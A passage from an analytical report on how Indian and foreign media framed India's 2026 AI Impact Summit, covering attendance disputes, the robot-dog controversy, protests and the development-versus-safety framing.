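The organisers did better with company leaders. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, all came. Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral also spoke. *Modi's chaotic AI summit showed India's clout and constraints* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by the Pakistani newspaper The News, says the main day was so full that Pichai and Altman had only five to 12 minutes each.

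Two missing speakers received much of the attention. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, cancelled a few days before his speech. A colleague later said he had been ill, and another executive led the company's delegation. Bill Gates withdrew hours before his keynote on 19 February, although the Gates Foundation had confirmed days earlier that he was coming. The foundation said it wanted to keep the focus on the summit's priorities. Nolan reported the withdrawal alongside renewed scrutiny of Gates's past contact with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Gates has called that contact an error of judgement and says it concerned only charitable work. According to Shaastra, Gates was in India throughout.

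Reporters had less information about why other companies were absent. Gusain (2026) wrote in *Apple, Perplexity, xAI*, an article for the Indian site Firstpost, that the absence of these three firms was impossible to overlook. Perplexity, an AI search company with an Indian-born chief executive, did not respond to questions. Gusain guessed that Apple stayed away because it would rather put AI into its devices than compete over models, and that Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, was too busy. In March, Shaastra wrote that Apple's absence "was explained as a deliberate strategic move". Neither article cites anything Apple said about the summit, so this explanation may have started as a guess.

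In stories like these, the measure of the event was who attended. The problem they describe is damage to India's prestige, so they fit neither the development frame nor the catastrophic-risk frame.

### The photograph

The summit's most widely shared image came from the leaders' day, when Modi called 13 technology executives on stage after his speech in connection with their commitment to "inclusive and multilingual" AI. *How Modi's AI handholding moment backfired*, an Associated Press report (O'Brien, 2026), describes Modi taking Altman's hand on one side and Pichai's on the other, and beckoning the whole line to raise their arms together. Altman and Amodei, who stood next to each other, avoided each other's hands for several seconds, then each raised a fist. Altman later said he had been "confused" about what Modi wanted them to do, and Anthropic declined to comment.

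Writers found at least three stories in it:

- **Rivalry between companies.** Bloomberg's *Altman-Amodei Hand-Holding Snub Goes Viral at India AI Event* (2026) opens with "Once a rival, always a rival". O'Brien recounted Amodei's departure from OpenAI and the two firms' recent quarrel over television advertisements. eNCA's *Summit photo op fails to unite AI startup rivals*, an AFP report, quoted a joke that not even India's prime minister could make the pair hold hands.
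- **Embarrassment for the host.** The Bloomberg report in The News counted the moment among the "miscues" that caught up with Modi. Nolan contrasted it with the summit's theme of global cooperation.
- **Corporate power.** Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, were more interested in the hands that did meet. For them the lasting image was of Modi with mostly American chief executives, all of them men, at a summit that had promised leadership by the Global Majority.

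The third reading is the most informative about who had influence, but the first was much easier to fit in a headline. O'Brien mentioned that Amodei and his colleagues had promised a clearer focus on safety when they founded Anthropic, but the disagreement about how to build powerful AI was background to a story about two men not holding hands. The photograph also drew attention away from the commitments that had brought the executives on stage.

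### Counting the crowd

Reported visitor numbers ranged from 250,000 to 600,000. Different reports often used the same figure to mean different things. Indian outlets usually give such figures in lakh, a unit of 100,000.

The figure of 250,000 first appeared as a forecast of visitors to the exhibition, which Republic World (2026) published on opening day. On 17 February Vaishnaw said more than 70,000 people had attended, according to Voice&Data's *Vaishnaw apologises for Day 1 chaos at India AI Impact Summit*. By the next morning he put the number at more than 250,000, most of them under 30, according to *Over 2.5 Lakh At AI Summit In Delhi On Day 2* (Mukesh, 2026). *The Talk* (2026), a bulletin from the Indian policy group CUTS, put the second day's crowd at nearly 200,000. Jett and Perlo gave 250,000 as the number of registered attendees. The figure is also easy to confuse with the 250,946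 people who signed a pledge on responsible AI for a world record.

Vaishnaw reported 300,000 registrations in Outlook Business' *India AI Impact Summit Extended Till February 21; Here's Why*, and separately said that nearly 250,000 people had toured the exhibition. Others soon treated the registration figure as attendance. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a former IT minister, spoke of "reported attendance over 300,000 already" in IANS's *Unlike thousands elsewhere, lakhs turned up for India AI Summit*, and Brookings later wrote that India had opened its doors to 300,000 people.

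Vaishnaw said the exhibition had received 500,000 visitors by the evening of 20 February, according to News On AIR's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw terms AI Impact Summit a grand success* (2026). Shaastra reported a similar total of "footfalls", which usually means entries, so a student who came on three days would be counted three times.

The government digital agency NeGD later reported that 600,000 people attended in person across all six days, alongside more than 900,000 online views. The in-person figure probably includes repeat visits. It is hard to reconcile 600,000 different people with 300,000 registrations, especially as Outlook Business reported that the organisers had stopped accepting new ones because the site was full. The government described the 600,000 simply as "attendees", while Alanoca and Okolo called them "recorded participants".

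This was by far the largest summit of the series, even if the highest attendance figure is set aside. Government supporters also treated its size as evidence of democratisation. Krishnan told the Brookings writers that opening the event was a deliberate effort to democratise it. NeGD's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 Witnessed Extensive Participation of Public* put the 600,000 figure in its headline and followed it with a statement that the government was "democratising the development and usage of technology". Chandrasekhar contrasted the Delhi crowd with the hundreds he said had gone to Bletchley, partly to explain the poor organisation.

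Bletchley's 100 or so guests were delegates at a closed meeting, while most of the people in New Delhi were visitors to an exhibition. It would be fairer to compare the Bletchley guest list with the invited audience on the leaders' day, but none of the large totals gives a separate figure for that audience.

Jeni Tennison, the campaigner who had commented on the Paris statement, wrote in Deccan Herald's *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public* that organisers had brought in students to boost the numbers and had put quantity ahead of quality. On her argument, a summit can admit far more people and still give them less say. She called Bletchley "undoubtedly an exclusive affair", but argued that the few civil society groups there sat at round tables with ministers and company heads, and that their influence was visible in the chair's summary.

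Some participants still valued the summit's openness. In Devex's *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit*, a UN Foundation representative described "amazing conversations" with young Indians who were using AI to build businesses and social projects. Another attendee told Devex that the excitement had reinforced the separation between groups. Attendees who spoke to Jett and Perlo said the summit was accessible to far more people than earlier ones but had fewer senior policymakers.

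### Civil society and the leaders' day

On 19 February, when heads of government and chief executives were in the building, the organisers admitted only people with invitations or valid badges. Krishnan said the exhibition was closed because the government did not want security restrictions to inconvenience the public. Gaurav's report that morning mostly covered practical details such as which gates to use, when to arrive and where to park.

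Hickok and colleagues treated the same day as a question of power, writing that organisers did not let civil society attend, even though campaigners and researchers had official sessions elsewhere in the programme. The four had helped run a side event with more than 400 participants. They credited India with creating more room for such groups, but said officials had "granted" the terms of inclusion instead of negotiating them. Alanoca and Okolo also reported the exclusion, and added that the summit's only all-women panel was held in a distant room, in the last slot on the last day.

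Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026) went further, calling strong civil society engagement on rights "woefully absent from the start". Campaigners had panels and accredited events at the summit, so the criticism is too sweeping if it means they had no place there. It is much more accurate about the sessions where leaders met.

Earlier summits had similar arrangements. According to AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact*, previous hosts had consistently kept the second day for closed meetings between governments and industry, and Hickok and colleagues note that the French organisers also restricted access to the main summit in Paris. India differed from those hosts by inviting several hundred thousand people and presenting the size of the crowd as proof of democracy.

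## How Indian outlets presented the summit

Indian journalists also disagreed about what the crowd meant. India TV (2026) listed the opening day's failures but also reported Vaishnaw's view that the number of people trying to get in showed how much India cared about AI. DT Next's *AI spectacle raises questions*, an editorial in a Chennai newspaper, said the event had the feel of "a jamboree or a political rally".

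Both judged how the summit reflected on India, as did much of the other Indian coverage. Some outlets reported a national achievement and others a national embarrassment. Other writers questioned the promise of development, asking who would get the jobs, electricity and profits.

### National achievement

Hindusthan Samachar's *India AI Summit Ignites Global Tech Revolution* (2026), published on the opening day, credited Modi with "heralding India's leadership in ethical, inclusive artificial intelligence". The news agency is linked to the RSS, the Hindu nationalist organisation from which Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) grew. The report's headline also mentioned "Viksit Bharat" (developed India), the government's slogan for making India a developed country by 2047. The opening paragraph cited 250,000 registrations, 3,250 speakers and 500 sessions, but these figures measure the size of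 the event and do not support the headline's claim of a revolution.

*AI Impact Summit 2026 begins in New Delhi* (Dwivedi, 2026), in the RSS-linked weekly Organiser, said India intended to become a "rule-maker and architect of the AI age". *India Hosts Global AI Impact Summit* (Chopra, 2026), an editorial on the English site of the Hindi daily Punjab Kesari, described a more modest government aim, for India to be a credible voice in a field that America and China dominate.

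Such stories present inclusion mainly as an area in which India leads the world. They still use the development frame, but the country, rather than the villager, goes from lacking AI to having it.

Some of the wording came straight from the government. An official release of 20 February, posted by Digital India, announced "Strong Global Endorsement of India's Responsible AI Vision". A day later, NDTV's report on the declaration, listed in NDTV's *Global Ai Impact Summit 2026* (2026), used the phrase "sweeping global endorsement". NDTV also ran an IANS story about Modi's monthly radio talk, in which he said the world had seen "Bharat's remarkable capabilities" in AI. Mathrubhumi's *World leaders ‘amazed’ by India’s use of AI to preserve ancient texts*, from the English site of a Malayalam daily, translated this as "amazing capabilities". Both headlines attributed the praise to Modi, so readers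 could see that it came from the summit's host.

This kind of coverage did mention catastrophic risk, but as something India had left behind. NewsBharati's *The Dawn of an AI-Driven Century* (2026) said that for five days India had "moved beyond the theoretical 'existential risks'" to show AI's practical impact. The Central Bureau of Communication's *Mann ki Baat English Feb 2026* (2026), a government booklet about the radio talk, says the summit moved "beyond the abstract fears of artificial intelligence" to measurable development. The similarity suggests a shared official line, although it is unclear which text came first.

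### One opinion article becomes "foreign media"

On 23 February, IANS's *India AI Impact Summit recognised as landmark event for Global South* (2026) reported how "the foreign media" saw the summit. It cited a single piece, the South African opinion article by Phasha, who chairs a body called the Centre for Alternative Political and Economic Thought. IANS named the website in its second paragraph and the writer in its third, but called the piece simply "an article". It left out the publisher's note that the views were not its own, and made other changes:

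| Phasha's article | The IANS report |
|---|---|
| "one of the most significant" AI gatherings hosted in the Global South | "the most significant" gatherings |
| Unnamed media outlets have called it the world's biggest AI summit | Foreign media describe it as the world's biggest |
| There were "logistical hiccups", such as long queues | Omitted |
| "Whether Africa can catch up within our generation is another question" | Omitted |

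The plural "gatherings" makes no sense in the IANS sentence, and is probably left over from Phasha's "one of".

Vaishnaw called the event "this world's biggest AI Summit" at a briefing on 17 February. Phasha then attributed the description to media outlets, and IANS reported it in India as foreign opinion. The phrase may have come from the Indian government, though Phasha could have found it elsewhere. Either way, a reader of the IANS report would not have guessed that the government was using it too.

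### Disorder on the opening day

On 16 February, security staff cleared the exhibition at about midday for Modi's visit, and the gates stayed closed until around 6 p.m. Exhibitors told Fortune (2026) that they had no warning. In a post that The Wire reprinted, Dhananjay Yadav, co-founder of NeoSapien, a Bengaluru maker of wearable AI devices, wrote of asking whether to take the devices along and hearing that others were leaving even laptops behind and that security would look after everything. Yadav left the devices, hoping Modi might notice them, and later found that they had been stolen.

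The theft led many reports, including The Week's *Day one of India AI Impact Summit sees thefts, long queues* (2026). Madhyamam's *Theft, chaos and robodog row mar India AI Impact Summit opening*, from the English site of another Malayalam daily, also reported queues from 7 a.m., overcrowded sessions and food stalls that took only cash. Several writers enjoyed the irony of the cash-only stalls, since India was promoting UPI, its instant payment system, as a model for other countries. But a month later, Shaastra cited visitors buying biryani with UPI as proof of the country's digital prowess. Both accounts may be right, since the event lasted six days and Shaastra says some order had returned by the second.

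Vaishnaw apologised on 17 February to "anybody" who had faced problems. The report by the agency PTI (Press Trust of India), published by Telangana Today as *Vaishnaw apologises for chaos at opening day of AI summit* (2026), began with the apology, but its opening sentence also quoted him calling the turnout "phenomenal". Outlook India's *Ashwini Vaishnaw Apologises for AI Summit Troubles* reported that Mallikarjun Kharge, president of the opposition Congress party, had accused the government of mismanagement. The argument was about planning and crowd control rather than AI.

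### The robot dog

On 17 February, Neha Singh, who teaches communications at Galgotias University, a private university near Delhi, showed a four-legged robot called Orion to DD News, the state television news channel. Singh said the university's Centre of Excellence had developed it. Newslaundry, a subscriber-funded site that often criticises other news organisations, gives the fullest account of how the media handled this claim in *From Orion to TJ* (2026). According to Newslaundry, DD's reporter called Orion a "cute little robot", praised the university for preparing students to make India a developed country by 2047, and never tried to check whether the robot was already on sale.

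Social media users quickly recognised the Unitree Go2, which a Chinese company sells for $1,600 and up, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026).

University representatives also told PTI that they had developed the robot, Newslaundry found. PTI also carried a press release, distributed by NewsVoir, that called Orion a "major crowd puller" and said the pavilion showcased more than 3.5 billion rupees' worth of AI. The passages Newslaundry quotes don't say who built the robot or that the university had bought it, and a reader who saw "applied robotics and intelligent systems integration" would probably have assumed it was the university's work.

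Government accounts then spread the story. The fact-checking site Alt News (2026) reports that the IT ministry posted part of the DD segment on X, and that Vaishnaw shared pictures of the robot in a post praising "Bharat's sovereign models". Both later deleted their posts, and DD deleted its video.

On 18 February the university first denied claiming to have built the robot. Officials told it to leave the exhibition, and a PTI story carried by The Wire reported that someone had cut off the pavilion's electricity. Later that day the university apologised and blamed its "ill-informed" representative. It said that in her "enthusiasm of being on camera" she had given wrong information, and that she did not have permission to speak to the press. The Hitavada's *Galgotias asked to leave AI Summit after showing Chinese robot* quoted the university as saying it had left "understanding the organiser's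 sentiment". Krishnan, the IT ministry's top civil servant, told reporters that "misinformation cannot be encouraged", but would not say whether the university had been right or wrong. He said the government just didn't want the controversy.

Alt News also checked another exhibit from the DD segment, a drone soccer arena that Singh had presented as India's first and as engineered entirely at the university. The drone closely resembled a South Korean company's product.

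Like Orion, the Go2 that the Indian technology company Wipro displayed as "TJ" got favourable coverage. A PTI video caption said Wipro had shown "its" robot dog. A Hindi headline on News18 India said the TJ dog had been a hit at the conference, and one on NDTV said a robotic dog had made its mark there. Newslaundry noted that Wipro's representative had not claimed to have built it. NDTV later reported that Galgotias had shown "a Chinese-made robotic dog as its own product", and gave the price of the Go2 in India. Newslaundry's *TV Newsance 333* summed up television's week as glowing coverage followed by confusion, outrage and "prime-time takedowns".

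Commentators and officials disagreed about what was to blame. Pande, in *Galgotias*, another article for Newslaundry, held DD's editors more responsible than its reporter. Pande argued that one exchange in the segment should have stopped them, in which a student, asked about a 3D printer, admitted that the university had merely provided it. "Are we reporting? Or airing a brochure?" Pande asked. DT Next blamed dishonesty in higher education and the wider culture. Government officials, who had publicised the robot themselves, treated the incident as one exhibitor's misconduct.

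### The Youth Congress protest

On 20 February, members of the Indian Youth Congress, the Congress party's youth wing, took off their shirts in an exhibition hall and held up T-shirts with slogans against the government and a trade deal with the United States. They shouted that the prime minister was "compromised". The protest lasted only a few minutes, according to PTI's account in Outlook India's *Indian Youth Congress Workers Protest Against PM Modi* (2026), but it stayed in the news for days.

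The protesters also complained about unemployment and inflation, as IANS reported in The Morung Express' *Youth Congress members stage shirtless protest at AI Summit, detained* (2026). Journalists mostly covered a fight between parties, though the complaint about unemployment could have led them to AI's effect on work. The Statesman's *Youth Congress stages shirtless protest at AI Impact Summit, BJP hits back* put the BJP's reply in the headline, and its summary quoted the BJP calling the protest "anti-India". ThePrint's *Youth Congress shirtless at AI summit* (2026) reported that the BJP called it "anti-national". Other opposition politicians criticised Congress too, among them Mayawati, leader of the Bahujan Samaj Party, as The Tribune reported.

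A Delhi court sent four protesters to police custody for five days. On 24 February police arrested the Youth Congress president, Uday Bhanu Chib, after nearly 15 hours of questioning. IANS's *Delhi Police arrest Youth Congress chief Uday Bhanu Chib* opens by citing police sources, who said he had tried to mislead them. These reports are about protest and policing in India, and AI appears only in the name of the event.

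### What the embarrassing stories left alone

Most of this criticism was about how the summit was run and did not question its purpose. Like the organisers, critics of the long queues wanted visitors to see the exhibits, and critics of the robot falsely presented as Indian wanted India to build its own.

Pande spends the first half of the article attacking a political culture that has "turned sycophancy into policy", and the second half praising developers working on AI for people who live in small towns with patchy internet or who speak no English. Pande met two brothers, one from Latur and one from Bhopal, who were excited to be part of the new technology, and called this "the real win of the summit". In its programme, Newslaundry also found Indian teams building practical tools for hospitals and farmers, and complained that the media had ignored them.

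The online news site ThePrint (2026) gave an unusually direct account of how it chose to cover the summit. Its readers' editor, Shailaja Bajpai, who writes about the outlet's journalism on behalf of its readers, argued that there was much more to the summit than the glitches. Rama Lakshmi, who edits opinion, ground reports and science, told Bajpai, "We didn't let the controversies cloud the larger purpose of AI summit". She defined that purpose as positioning India on the map of the future, and said traffic, crowd control and the Galgotias controversy were a "tiny part" of the coverage.

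The column partly defends ThePrint's coverage, with Bajpai pointing out that the outlet did report the mismanagement and published an in-depth profile of Galgotias. But most of the column's examples of what reporters found inside are useful products: a scam detector from the telecoms company Airtel, a robot at the Bihar state pavilion and a farming system designed for local conditions. One reporter was pleasantly surprised to see "so much implementable work". The column mentions regulation as a subject of debate but doesn't describe any of the arguments. An outlet can therefore resist official publicity and report the embarrassments while still sharing the host's idea of what the summit was for.

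DT Next was a partial exception. In an editorial that said little about development, the paper objected to the open admission that the government had presented as democratic. It cited Britain's 100 guests and France's 1,000 or so as signs of a serious event, and argued that credibility depends on the quality of the delegates. This challenged the host's claim about inclusion, but DT Next was concerned with prestige and wanted a more exclusive summit.

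### Criticism of the promise itself

Other writers asked whether the summit would bring the promised benefits even if it ran smoothly, often starting from the investment figures that supporters used. Reliance and its subsidiary Jio pledged $110 billion, Adani pledged $100 billion, and Microsoft said it was on track to invest $50 billion across the Global South. Phasha saw these sums as a sign of confidence in the Global South, while Sinha (2026), in *India's AI Carnival*, saw them as preparation for "the Indian landing pad for American AI".

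Writing in People's Democracy, the weekly paper of the Communist Party of India (Marxist), Sinha argues that the Reliance and Adani pledges are essentially property and energy projects, in which Indian companies will supply the land, power and cooling while the chips and models come from America. India's IT industry, which employs about 5.7 million people, is meanwhile losing the routine work on which it grew. Sinha says TCS cut more than 12,000 jobs in 2025, and notes that TCS and Infosys used the summit to announce partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose tools threaten the same kind of work. Sinha proposes public money for basic research and protection for Indian AI companies.

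Sinha's argument is a complete frame in Entman's sense, and every part of it differs from the government's. Sinha sees the problem as dependence and the cause as a policy of courting foreign technology. This is also a party's argument. Sinha treats the robot dog as a symbol of Modi's whole technology strategy, but one university's stall is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion.

*India's AI Summit Was a Trade Fair Dressed in Sanskrit*, from the Decode newsletter of the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, has no party affiliation and pays more attention to individuals. It contrasts the slogan "welfare for all" with the experience of Sana, a 13-year-old in the state of Jharkhand. She cannot get into the national education database because someone made a data-entry error years ago when enrolling her in Aadhaar, India's digital identity system. Her mother has travelled to the state capital several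 times to correct it. At the summit, officials promoted the same digital infrastructure as an export. The article also describes a panel on children's safety where an official discussed a child who had died by suicide after becoming emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, then announced that AI would replace the human volunteers on a counselling helpline.

These are objections to how the government pursues development. BOOM repeats Brakel's complaint that the official outcome left out loss of control, but it closes with its own questions about lost jobs, faulty records, dependence on foreign computing and who is responsible when a chatbot gives bad advice.

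A column in The Wire by a fellow of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, called the summit a "massive business oriented trade fair" that emphasised profits more than the ethics in Modi's speech. But most of the column is about how far India is behind in AI. India's data centres had a capacity of 1.3 gigawatts in 2025, against 9.5 in China and 38.7 in the United States, and its national AI programme had about 38,000 advanced chips. The column treats water mainly as another bottleneck, since cooling data centres takes a great deal of it and cities such as Bengaluru are already short. It does not discuss what the shortages mean for residents.

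Apar Gupta, a digital rights lawyer, did a "rough keyword analysis" of the summit's agenda in another article for The Wire. He found that words such as "innovation", "growth" and "scale" were common in the programme, while "surveillance", "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of high-level sessions. The method is crude, because speakers can discuss discrimination under any title, but the results support BOOM's complaint that some subjects had no obvious place on the stage.

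National Herald, a newspaper linked to the Congress party, published two articles of uneven quality. *Is India ready for AI?* (2026) noted that the summit had moved the focus from AI safety to AI for development, and argued that companies would keep the technology and the profits without being held accountable. Prabal's *AI Impact Summit embarrasses some, deludes others* focused on India's dependence on American technology and its small share of AI patents. It also converted an Indian budget of 1,000 crore rupees (10 billion) to $12 million, about a tenth of the real value, which exaggerates the gap with China's spending.

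### Did advertising or access shape the coverage?

Prabal accused the Indian media of glossing over the country's weaknesses because they were "happy to receive lavish advertisements from the government and tech companies", but gave no figures, contracts or examples to support this. The Centre for Financial Accountability (2026), an Indian advocacy group, similarly accused state-backed media of "uncritical praise", but added that even those outlets could not hide the summit's failures.

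Indian newspapers discount an already low cover price, and households recover much of the cost by selling old copies for recycling, according to GIJN, an international network of investigative journalists. Publishers with so little income from readers depend heavily on advertisers. Pressure from advertisers is therefore plausible across the industry, but that alone does not establish that an advertiser changed any particular story about the summit.

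Galgotias University has the best-documented commercial ties to news outlets. Goyal (2026), in *The making of Galgotias*, reported for Newslaundry that the university hosted a youth summit for the Republic network on its campus in 2024 and launched a media degree with the India Today Group in 2025. The morning after Galgotias left the exhibition, the Economic Times ran a half-page advertisement about the university's investment in AI. In April, the university bought full-page advertisements in leading newspapers. An IANS report in Lokmat Times, *Social media mocks Galgotias University ads after AI Summit row* (2026), mainly covered the jokes people made about them.

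These facts show that money changed hands or that organisations worked together, but they don't connect the money to the robot-dog coverage. Newslaundry found DD News, PTI, News18 and NDTV repeating or embellishing the story, while Goyal's examples involve India Today, Republic and the Economic Times. The NewsVoir release is better evidence of publicity passing into news, because a national agency distributed a text written for the university. Even there, the problem could be weak labelling and a lack of checking, without any deal over coverage.

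Claims about official access are weaker still. Pande argues that journalists and universities have learned that loyalty brings rewards, and cites an Indian Express report that Galgotias received a bigger booth than four of the elite Indian Institutes of Technology combined. That may be evidence of favour towards a university, but not towards a newspaper. DD News is a simpler case, since the state owns it. For private outlets, the tight schedule is enough to explain much of the official language, because ministers and their press releases could be quoted quickly and for free, while checking their claims took time.

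### Hindi and other languages

Most Indians follow the news in languages other than English, so the English-language press is a poor guide to what the whole country read. Hindi television headlines about TJ celebrated a Chinese robot as readily as English ones did. On the English sites of two Malayalam dailies, Madhyamam stressed theft and queues, while Mathrubhumi relayed Modi's praise. These headlines and translations are too few to show whether Hindi or Malayalam papers generally favoured one kind of story, and English editions may choose stories for a different audience.

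### From July to October

Later events provide a rough test of whether Indian outlets took their language from officials. If they did, their stories should have changed when officials began to talk differently.

On 7 July, Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, spoke in Geneva at the UN dialogue on AI governance, which the New Delhi declaration had not mentioned. IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026) used his word "safe" in its headline, although it does not appear in the declaration. The report consists almost entirely of his speech, including his call to close "glaring capacity gaps" in the Global South. He also said that India's summit had reflected the principle of upholding human rights. IANS did not point out that the declaration never mentions human rights.

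In September the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, was in New York for the UN General Assembly. Hindustan Times' *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South* (2026) took its headline from his appeal in a speech there. Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’* (2026) covered the same speech alongside a campaign, led by Finland and Norway, for stronger international oversight of frontier AI, so readers could see that other governments were asking for common safety standards while India asked for inclusion.

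A few days later Jaishankar co-chaired a session on AI and maritime security. IANS's *EAM Jaishankar calls for harnessing AI potential, mitigating emerging risks* (2026) was based on his post on X, including its mention of cyber attacks on ships and undersea infrastructure. He wrote that "the New Delhi Declaration" emphasised "secure and trustworthy systems", which IANS paraphrased as "safe and reliable". IANS also attributed the declaration to a recent summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies. Jaishankar didn't specify which summit he meant, and the four aims he listed closely match four of the seven pillars agreed in February. Either the BRICS governments reused the wording or IANS named the wrong summit.

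The Hindi daily Jagran reported the same remarks in *जयशंकर की वैश्विक मंच से अपील* (2026). The article's opening is close to a translation of the IANS lead, with opportunities, consequences and risks in the same order, so Hindi readers were probably getting agency copy too.

IANS was less deferential about Jaishankar's main UN speech, in which he defended each nation's right to shape its own AI. Its report, carried by Prokerala as *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026), noted that he called for reform of international institutions without setting out a specific proposal. Deccan Chronicle labelled *India’s AI and Digital Innovations Take Centre Stage at India Day* (2026) a press release in the byline.

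*The door is open*, an opinion piece published in the Hindustan Times on 18 September 2026, urged India to use legislation to shape global AI safety and argued that this could set an example of inclusive governance for emerging economies.

PTI's report of 4 October departs most clearly from the other news coverage. Donald Trump and the heads of leading American technology companies had just signed a voluntary safety pact, and PTI asked Indian industry figures what their country should do. Business Standard's version, *Industry experts call for India-specific AI safety rules, not US model* (2026), quotes Srikanth Velamakanni, chairman of the IT trade association Nasscom, as saying that safety must stay ahead of capability "to prevent catastrophic risks". He also wanted to ensure that people in the Global South would not lose access to frontier models, and he called self-regulation "woefully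 insufficient". Rediff's *Why India Needs A Unique AI Safety Framework* (2026), an edited version of the same story, lists large-scale cyber attacks and electoral interference among the country's main concerns, ahead of deepfakes and fraud.

Four days later Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) led with the timetable, and The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) mentioned safety in its headline. PTI had raised the subject before the minister's announcement, but its sources had a stake in the outcome, and several ran or advised companies that any new rules would affect.

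## How outlets outside India presented the summit

Foreign journalists, like Indian ones, wrote about who would gain from AI and who would miss out, but they were less willing to accept the Indian government's answer. The government claimed that India could speak for developing countries and was also a leading AI power. As evidence of India's strength, Vaishnaw cited a Stanford University study that ranked the country third in "AI vibrancy", behind the United States and China. The Economist reported this, according to *‘Global summit-turned-hype show’ to ‘unignorable market’* (2026), one of several reviews of foreign coverage on the Indian news site ThePrint.

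Western outlets mostly took seriously India's claim to speak for other countries, but doubted its claim to be a leading power. None of the main reports treated danger from AI itself as the central problem, although several mentioned that the earliest summits had focused on it.

### Doubts about India's capacity

In passages that ThePrint quoted, The Economist wrote that a series that began as an earnest discussion of risks had "morphed into something like a giant trade show". On whether India could compete, it reported that the country cannot make the chips on which AI depends, and that people in the industry admitted its AI sector "remains small". It also called India's 900 million internet users, who are online for an average of seven hours a day, an "unignorable market for AI companies looking to hoover up data", praise that values Indians for what foreign companies can collect from them.

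Abhishek Singh, who runs the government's IndiaAI programme, told The Economist that India was not trying to "burn millions of GPUs" (specialised chips) to build artificial general intelligence. The magazine was therefore judging India partly by its standing in a race that Singh said it had not joined. But Vaishnaw had invited that comparison with other countries by citing the Stanford ranking.

In another article, which ThePrint's *Optimism, with caution* (2026) summarised, The Economist warned that the benefits of India's data-centre boom "may prove temporary". Capacity had nearly tripled since 2020, helped by generous terms. Foreign owners would pay no tax on their centres until 2047, and centres in Navi Mumbai paid 40 per cent less for electricity than other commercial users. A third article challenged the slogan of inclusion most directly, though it had almost nothing to do with AI.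 According to ThePrint's *Global media sums up India’s AI summit as a mix of ambition* (2026), it described police closing roads to everyone but VIPs one evening, so that ordinary visitors had to walk more than a mile to find a taxi. The Economist concluded that a summit meant to show India's modern face had instead displayed its "retrograde VIP culture".

The Financial Times presented American power and Indian weakness as parts of the same problem. Kaushik, in *India's AI Summit highlighted the limits of the country's AI ambitions*, reported that the United States and its technology companies had largely dismissed India's push for global AI governance. In the passages ThePrint quoted, Modi called for countries to share technology, while White House official Kratsios "totally" rejected any global framework. That contrast is sharper than the draft declaration justifies, because its measures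 were already voluntary.

A Financial Times column by Veena Venugopal was harsher about India, calling much of the government's AI programme "lip service". India spends less than 0.7 per cent of its GDP on research and development, against more than 2.5 per cent in China and 3.5 per cent in the United States. The newspaper also argued, in a passage ThePrint quoted alongside the column, that India could not credibly lead the Global South in AI while depending on other countries' technology.

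If that is right, each of India's two claims holds only if the other does. *New Delhi summit highlights India's AI ambitions*, from the American news site Semafor, instead presents India's advantage as putting AI to use on a very large scale, even without a model to rival the American and Chinese ones. The article quotes Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying "We can do experiments with hundreds of millions of people". Such experiments would benefit Anthropic, but it is less clear that they would benefit the people involved. Which view is more convincing depends on what poorer countries want from India. If they want a farming assistant that works in local languages, India can lead by showing how to deploy one. If they fear that a foreign supplier will cut them off, experience of using that supplier's products won't help much.

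### Consumers, producers and jobs

Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke asked how India could go from being AI's keenest consumer to a serious producer. In her column, which ThePrint reprinted as *India can sell its vision, but it can't spectacle its way to AI power* (2026), she reported that India had the second-largest number of ChatGPT users and that its downloads of generative AI apps grew by 207 per cent in 2025, against 63 per cent in the United States. She cautioned that much of this growth came from free trials, and that people who quoted adoption figures that week rarely mentioned India's population of 1.4 billion.

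She also said that politicians in rich countries promote AI as a remedy for ageing populations and labour shortages, whereas India has a huge young workforce looking for jobs. If AI replaces entry-level work before India creates other work, the social damage could be worse there than in the countries that sell the technology.

Bose and Dutta (2026) focused mainly on jobs in *India's summit captures AI hubris and angst*, a column for Reuters' commentary service, Breakingviews. They noted that India already struggles to create the 8 million jobs it needs each year for new workers. Modi said retraining must become a mass movement, while executives told the columnists in private that it was the government's problem. Bose and Dutta concluded that India had missed a chance to set the Global South's agenda on jobs.

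Outlets outside India were slightly unfair to say there was no substantial discussion of job losses. One of the summit's seven working groups dealt with skills, the declaration mentions principles for retraining, and companies had promised to publish data that would help governments track AI's effect on work. But none of this settled who would pay. The technology lawyer Mishi Choudhary told TIME that she was "still waiting for discussions on job eliminations", as well as on power infrastructure and the effects on artists.

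### The middle powers

Much of the Western coverage was about countries caught between the United States and China. Journalists called them "middle powers", meaning states that cannot match either one but might have influence if they acted together. It is unclear which countries count. Perrigo gave Europe, Canada and India as examples, so the term covers some of the world's richest countries as well as India, which hosted the summit for poorer ones.

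*At AI Summit, India tries to find a way* (2026), a New York Times report also published by the Oman Observer, opened with a race between America and China in which India had "a pitch for those left behind". The newspaper wrote that India was presenting itself as a moral voice for smaller developing countries. One academic called this a "third-way alternative" and considered it sensible for a country with no clear advantage in AI. The article then moved on to fighter jets, trade deals and American tariffs, so readers learned more about Indian foreign policy than about who lacked access to AI.

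The article named the leaders of Spain, Bolivia, Mauritius and Sri Lanka among those attending. This selection also suited the theme, since three of the four were from the Global South, although most of the leaders India had announced were European.

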